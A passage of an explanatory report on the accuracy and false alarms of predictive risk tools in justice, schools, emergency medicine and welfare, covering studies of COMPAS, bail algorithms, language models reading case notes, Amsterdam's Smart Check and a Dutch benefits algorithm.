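
This is a milder problem than Barreñada and colleagues found with ovarian tumours, where the estimates for a single patient typically spanned 39 percentage points. However, they measured the spread of the estimates, while Singh and Castillo measured whether models put a prisoner on the same side of a threshold. Models that estimate a prisoner's risk at 55% and 95% differ by 40 points, but both place him above a 50% threshold. Singh and Castillo also required every model to assign higher risk to worse answers and to have similar error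 rates across groups, which may have excluded some of the more unusual models.

One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, so that he counts as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies him as one. Compared with the basic model, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. This is much like raising the threshold for flagging prisoners, with the advantage that nobody is flagged because of an arbitrary choice between models.

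All 78 models can agree about a man and still be wrong. The version of RisCanvi in use had a different weakness: it missed 84% of the people who returned to prison, though it wrongly flagged only 5% of those who stayed out.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

A model can also predict individual outcomes accurately and still give an agency little new information. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scores pupils on their risk of not graduating from high school. Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated it in 2023 and found that it ranked pupils well, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence as suggesting weak or null effects.

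Perdomo and colleagues also argued that the state could direct help about as well by looking only at pupils' schools and districts. For example, suppose that ten schools have 100 pupils each, and that 40% of pupils fail to graduate in two of the schools and 5% in the other eight, for a total of 120 pupils. Helping all 200 pupils in the two worst schools would reach 80 of the 120. A model that picked the 200 pupils with the highest individual risk scores might reach 88. To reach those eight additional pupils, the state would have to build a database of children's records and label 200 individuals as likely failures.

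Good individual scores would be much more useful if dropouts were spread evenly across schools. With 12 future dropouts in each school, helping two whole schools would reach only 24 of the 120. Schools also need effective help to offer. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. That result is evidence for the programme as a whole, including the advisers, and doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

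### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think problems like these justify a general presumption against such tools. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use that term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They found 47 examples in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the AFST. They argue that seven flaws recur:

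- an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters;
- the people in the training data differ from those the tool will score;
- social outcomes are hard to predict with any method;
- error rates differ between groups, and a technical adjustment cannot remove the underlying causes;
- people cannot properly contest a decision, and letting them do so would use up much of the time the tool saves;
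- people change their behaviour to get a better score.

The first flaw can undermine even a perfect predictor. If a pupil is certain to leave her school because her family is moving, extra tutoring will not keep her there. A decision can also change the outcome, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. COMPAS illustrates the last flaw, because it asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be beaten up to send them a message, and most defendants can guess which answer is safer.

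Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer should have to justify it by answering 27 questions about the flaws. Institutions defend these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and that defence fails for a tool that is none of these.

The argument for moving the burden of proof is strong when a public agency can detain people or take their children, because the agency holds the data and the people it flags do not. The evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Wang and colleagues accepted findings about a similar system, or their own reasoning, as partial evidence, and they chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, not at random. Their survey shows that the flaws are common in prominent systems, but it does not measure how much harm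 each flaw does. A tool with a slight mismatch between arrests and crimes is counted as having the same flaw as one with a large mismatch.

The definition also leaves out tools that do not use machine learning, so the presumption would not apply to the TSA's list of suspicious behaviours, although the list was supported by less evidence than most statistical models. Wang and colleagues make exceptions for low stakes, such as a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

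### The comparison with human judgment

The main alternative to these tools is usually a person, and the tools' defenders say critics hold software to a standard no judge or caseworker could meet. Judges, like the tools, learn from arrests rather than crimes, and they see outcomes only for the defendants they release. A defendant also cannot see how much weight a judge gave each factor.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple formulas predicted as well as clinicians or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compiled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, clinicians were in eight, and 65 were roughly ties. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician may not. But the number of ties shows that formulas' advantage in accuracy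 is often small.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison of an algorithm with real judges, using bail cases from New York City. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the study relied on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The court assigns cases at random, so both see similar defendants. The algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers already know how the other 80 behaved. If fewer of those 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

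In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky defendants whose charge was minor and treating low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it was more consistent.

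These gains come from a simulation with a complex machine-learning model, so they do not show what the simpler tools in most courts achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) in which following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations would have produced more errors and more false positives than the judges' own decisions. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing those judges' decisions where they went wrong improved the results, but replacing every decision improved or worsened them depending on how much weight one gives to each type of error.

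Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave online participants short descriptions of defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants' pooled answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and previous convictions did as well as either.

But these participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment without this feedback, and people did considerably worse. Giving more information about each defendant also increased the algorithms' advantage over people. Judges and hotline screeners seldom get prompt feedback, so the second experiment is more realistic in that respect. But both experiments make people look better at prediction than they would be in practice, because real case files contain many irrelevant details that the short descriptions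 left out.

Dressel and Farid's results are better evidence that COMPAS is needlessly complex than that human judgment is accurate. The studies of judges and clinicians show that a formula can predict better than a professional, but it may still predict poorly. Suppose the judges in Dana's court, working alone, demanded bail from 200 defendants, 50 of whom would have missed their hearing. The tool also flags 200 defendants, 70 of whom would have missed theirs. Using the tool would catch 20 more likely absences and prevent 20 needless bail orders, but 130 people who would have attended their hearing would still face bail.

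Which comparison matters more depends on whether somebody has to make the decision anyway. A court must decide whether to release Dana, so it should ask whether the tool would choose better than the judge. A school does not have to search its pupils' messages for signs of violence, and a state does not have to give every 13-year-old a dropout score. For these uses, beating a human forecaster is not enough, because the school or state could choose not to make individual predictions.

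## Ways to reduce false alarms and how well they work

Courts deciding whether to release people will make mistakes with or without a risk tool, but they can reduce the number of false alarms or the harm each one does. Recalibrating a formula or refitting it to local cases corrects estimates that are too high, but when the predicted harm is rare, most flags are still wrong. Many other remedies leave the formula alone and change what staff do before or after it produces a score.

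### A second check before action

The agency in the 1% example screens 100,000 people, and its tool raises 800 correct flags and 9,900 false ones. Suppose staff check every flag before acting on it, and the check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 720 correct flags and 990 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 7.5% to 42%.

The checks wrongly clear 80 of the harmful cases the tool had found, so the two stages together catch 72% of harmful cases instead of 80%. The agency also has to carry out 10,700 checks, which would take 5,350 hours at half an hour each.

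The calculation assumes that the check makes its mistakes independently of the tool, which isn't true if both rely on the same misleading record. A pharmacist who doubts a patient's NarxCare score and rechecks the state database will still find prescriptions for the patient's dog under the patient's name, but a call to the vet would show that the drugs were for the dog. In the table, a misleading entry causes some of the false flags, and staff who read the same entry confirm 90% of those flags, the same rate as for correct flags.

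| False flags caused by an entry that both stages read | False flags left after the check | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 42% |
| 10% | 1,782 | 29% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 13% |
| All | 8,910 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the check simply discards one flag in ten, whether or not the flag is correct. Even in the second row, the number of remaining false flags nearly doubles.

The Dutch tax authority uses several checks to find carousel fraud, in which one company in a chain of European traders charges value added tax and keeps the money. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined the system in 2025 in its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van Financiën*. An algorithm scores companies using their tax returns and data about their directors. Experts then review the highest-scoring companies and pass on only those with anomalies they cannot explain. Regional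 offices follow up with questions, inspections of the accounts or visits.

The experts' check is only partly independent, because they read tax returns as well as public sources. A visit is a better check because it can reveal that a company's warehouse is empty, which a tax return cannot. The experts told the auditors that without the algorithm they would miss much of the fraud or find it later. In 2022 the algorithm led the authority to six fraudsters and prevented an estimated €522,000 in losses, while the country may lose about €1.5 billion a year to this kind of fraud. The six cases are little evidence of accuracy without a count of the honest companies the algorithm flagged. The authority also has no plan for monitoring what the algorithm contributes and has not decided how well it needs to perform.

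### Structured professional judgment

Structured professional judgment leaves the conclusion to the assessor, who can ask a defendant why he missed an earlier court date and treat a hospital stay differently from a holiday. The assessor can also consider facts in the person's favour, which many checklists leave out. One tool, the SAPROF, consists entirely of these protective factors, such as steady work. *The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for Violence Risk (SAPROF)*, by Burghart, de Ruiter and colleagues, combined the research on the tool and found that it predicted which people would not be violent, both in institutions and after discharge. De Ruiter helped develop the tool.

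There is fairly strong evidence that some structure is better than none. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), compared 45,673 judgments and found an advantage for tools. The advantage persisted after adjustment for weaknesses in the studies and did not depend on the population or setting. Earlier reviews relied on much weaker studies. According to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, two-thirds of those studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a substitute for unstructured judgments.

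Researchers have directly compared trained people's judgment with fixed formulas in at least 44 samples, and neither was clearly more accurate. If the two rank people equally well, they will probably raise about the same number of false alarms.

The comparison may be unfair to the psychologist, because many studies test an unweighted checklist instead of her final rating. *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* points out that researchers often leave out that rating and add up the scores for the separate factors, which the manual for the HCR-20 warns against.

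Vargen, Jackson and Hart tested the final judgments in *Interrater Reliability, Concurrent Validity, and Predictive Validity*. Research assistants read only case files and rated offenders with the RSVP, guidelines for assessing sexual violence, and with two formulas. The results suggest that guided judgment can outperform the formulas. Hart co-wrote the RSVP, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. On the other hand, the assistants could not question anybody, so the study left out one of the method's main advantages.

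Supporters of structured judgment also argue that it is more useful for managing risk, as Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* explains. This may be the better argument if structured judgment and formulas are equally accurate. A formula gives Dana a risk of 33%, while an officer who has talked to her may learn that she needs a reminder or a lift to court. But interviewing a defendant takes much longer than filling in three boxes. Assessors can also make exceptions for bad reasons, and judges who overruled a bail algorithm usually did worse than the algorithm.

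### Asking when an answer is missing

Every tool needs a rule for blank answers. Some count a blank as a no, which tends to produce missed cases. For example, a "don't know" on the DASH form adds nothing to the total, and the Dutch version of OxRec scores everybody as free of severe mental illness. Michigan's software instead treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, which produced false positives. Designers can also make the tool prompt for the missing answer or withhold a result until it is entered.

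Asking every question wastes time, because many answers cannot change the outcome. Suppose the officer knows that Dana is under 26 and has missed a court date, but not whether she has another pending charge. Her risk is 33% without one and 45% with one, and both are above the 25% threshold, so the officer doesn't need to find out. If the officer instead doesn't know whether she has missed a court date, her risk could be 13% or 33%. Those fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the officer has to ask.

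In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this approach on six scores that emergency doctors use. In the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. A patient with two recorded points and no result for troponin, a blood test worth up to two points, could be in either category. A patient with no recorded points would be at low risk whatever the test showed.

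The study used 1,200 invented patients. A language model wrote their notes and left out some facts, so that half the cases lacked enough information to determine the risk category. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each note and marked every fact as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated which categories were still possible and sent questions to a simulated clinician. Vera Zúñiga compared three rules for handling missing facts, and also had a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, do the whole task alone.

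| | Ask for every missing fact | Ask only if it could change the category | Treat missing facts as normal | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliable clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Questions per patient | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| **Unreliable clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
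| Category too low | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.5% |

Asking only the relevant questions halved the number asked without reducing accuracy. Treating missing information as normal placed about one in twelve patients in too low a risk category.

The unreliable clinician could not answer 10% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 5%. With this clinician, the systems that asked for missing facts were right about 97% of the time when they gave a category, compared with about 90% for the system that treated missing facts as normal. The table scores the systems that asked slightly lower only because it counts a refusal to give a category as an error.

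This method mainly prevents missed cases, and it can add false alarms. When the code could not get an answer, Vera Zúñiga had it assign the highest category still possible. With the unreliable clinician, this put roughly one in ten patients in too high a category. That may be sensible in an emergency department, where it means more tests. In a fraud office, the same approach would recreate Michigan's rule of treating people who don't respond as guilty. An office that wants to protect honest claimants should leave an unanswered case open until someone reaches the claimant.

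Missing facts are common in real records too. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the risk category, and only 13% of the reports for the HEART score did. Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category in 69%. These percentages are more informative than the near-perfect ones in the table, which come from tidy notes and a simulated clinician.

The method is also limited to facts that the formula already uses, and more testing won't change that. Once the officer has filled in Dana's three answers, the software prompts for nothing more, although the reason for her missed date could move her well below the threshold.

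### Language models that read case notes

A language model could find some of those reasons in the notes that caseworkers and doctors already write. Whether this reduces errors depends on how many facts the model misreads.

Vera Zúñiga's study measured some of these mistakes in notes that contained traps, such as readings from an earlier visit or in different units. The model had to support every fact with a quote, and the code rejected any quote that was not in the note. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes recorded a symptom as absent when the note did not mention it, about 26 times in the 1,200 notes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, marked as unknown 17% of the findings that were recorded as absent in the notes. This was less harmful because it led to an extra question rather than a wrong score.

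Claude Opus 5.5, working alone, was the most accurate system on a messier set of notes with typos and abbreviations (99.8%, against 98.6% for the code with Haiku). But 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. With the unreliable clinician, it answered before it had enough facts to determine the category in 2.7% of cases. The code never did this when it asked for missing facts.

The real case reports were harder to read correctly. In 5 to 7% of them, a misread fact made the correct category look impossible, so no further question could have corrected the result. Most of these mistakes involved the HEART score, which includes a doctor's impression of how strongly the patient's story suggests a heart problem.

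The language model and the code together removed nearly all of the errors caused by treating blanks as normal, and introduced a smaller number of new ones. The balance could be worse when the fact being searched for is rare. Suppose a child protection agency has a model search the files of 100,000 families for a history of violence, which 2,000 of them have. If the model finds every true case but also wrongly finds such a history in 1% of the other files, it will add a false history to 980 families, and about a third of the histories it records will be wrong. Requiring an exact quote would stop the model from inventing a sentence, but it could still attribute a neighbour's violence to the father.

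Emergency medicine is also a favourable setting because each score uses a defined set of facts. Nobody has a fixed list of the facts that matter in a caseworker's notes, and a model cannot recover details the caseworker chose to leave out.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a better tool from the start and to test it openly before relying on it. The city's caseworkers screen every welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to take over the screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among those it sent.

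Smart Check's designers took many of the precautions that critics ask for. They left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes, and used 15 other facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses. They chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain, and the city gave journalists the code. An employee would check each flag, according to the government's Algorithm Register. A council of benefit recipients and advocates still opposed the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

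Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model. A wrong flag marks an application that did not need investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
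| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It did so by reweighting the past cases used for training. Among applications that needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from others. It did the reverse for applications that did not need investigating.

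In tests, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model worse for full-time parents. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

These gains disappeared when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the share who needed investigating hardly changed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often.

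Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model was trained on a group in which problems were far more common. Raising the threshold would have led to fewer investigations but would not have explained the reversed bias.

Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one pilot in twelve. A longer test could have shown whether chance was the reason, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months. But the city would have had to test the model on real applicants while suspecting that it discriminated against some of them.

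The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Applicants went back to being screened by caseworkers, whose errors the model was meant to correct. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Testing exposed the model's problem quickly, whereas the Dutch probation service used OxRec with swapped formulas for about seven years.

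### Offering help instead of a penalty

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a tool would also make mistakes, but most would lead to an unnecessary letter or phone call.

Since the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, has used a tool called "Persoonlijk begeleiden" ("personal guidance") to identify parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare allowance. A staff member then offers to explain the system, correct the parent's details or help arrange a payment plan.

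The agency's first version, from 2020, was a predictive model. The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that it took too little account of what parents could afford, so staff offered help to some who said they could easily repay. In 2022 the agency replaced it with a simple search that ranks parents by the number of repayments they owe and their ability to pay. Including ability to pay addressed one cause of false positives, and the agency no longer needed a prediction.

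Between 2022 and the audit, staff approached 7,885 parents, and by June 2024 they had finished helping 1,841. They had lowered 536 repayment demands and raised 296, though an early correction can prevent a larger debt later. Staff estimated that 80 to 90% of their contacts with parents came from the algorithm, and the Court of Audit concluded that it had great added value. These figures do not show how many parents would have fallen into debt without the help.

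The Court was much more critical of what happened to the information. The staff who guide parents work in supervision teams and often also have enforcement duties. They store their notes in a system that the agency's fraud staff can read, and the system also records when a parent refuses a correction. The Court could not rule out that a conversation meant to help a parent would lead to a fraud investigation.

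This could undo much of the benefit of offering help. Suppose an unnecessary call takes €5 worth of a parent's time, and one such call in 100 leads to a fraud investigation that costs her €5,000 in stress and lost work. The average cost of a false positive is then €55 instead of €5. Parents who know about the shared notes may also turn down help they need, especially if the agency has wrongly accused them before.

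The Court also found that the agency had no up-to-date privacy assessment, which data protection law requires, and had not tested whether the algorithm indirectly favoured some groups when selecting people to help. The agency had given the algorithm a low priority, partly because it was meant to provide a service and partly because the agency wanted to develop a new predictive algorithm. The Court expected the minister to control the risks better during 2025.

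On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* reported, citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register. An earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, attributed delays in registering the agency's algorithms to new developments and a shortage of staff. Registration would let parents see how the agency chose them. The agency would also have to store the notes where fraud staff cannot read them, to keep an offer of help from turning into an investigation. This requires no change to the algorithm.
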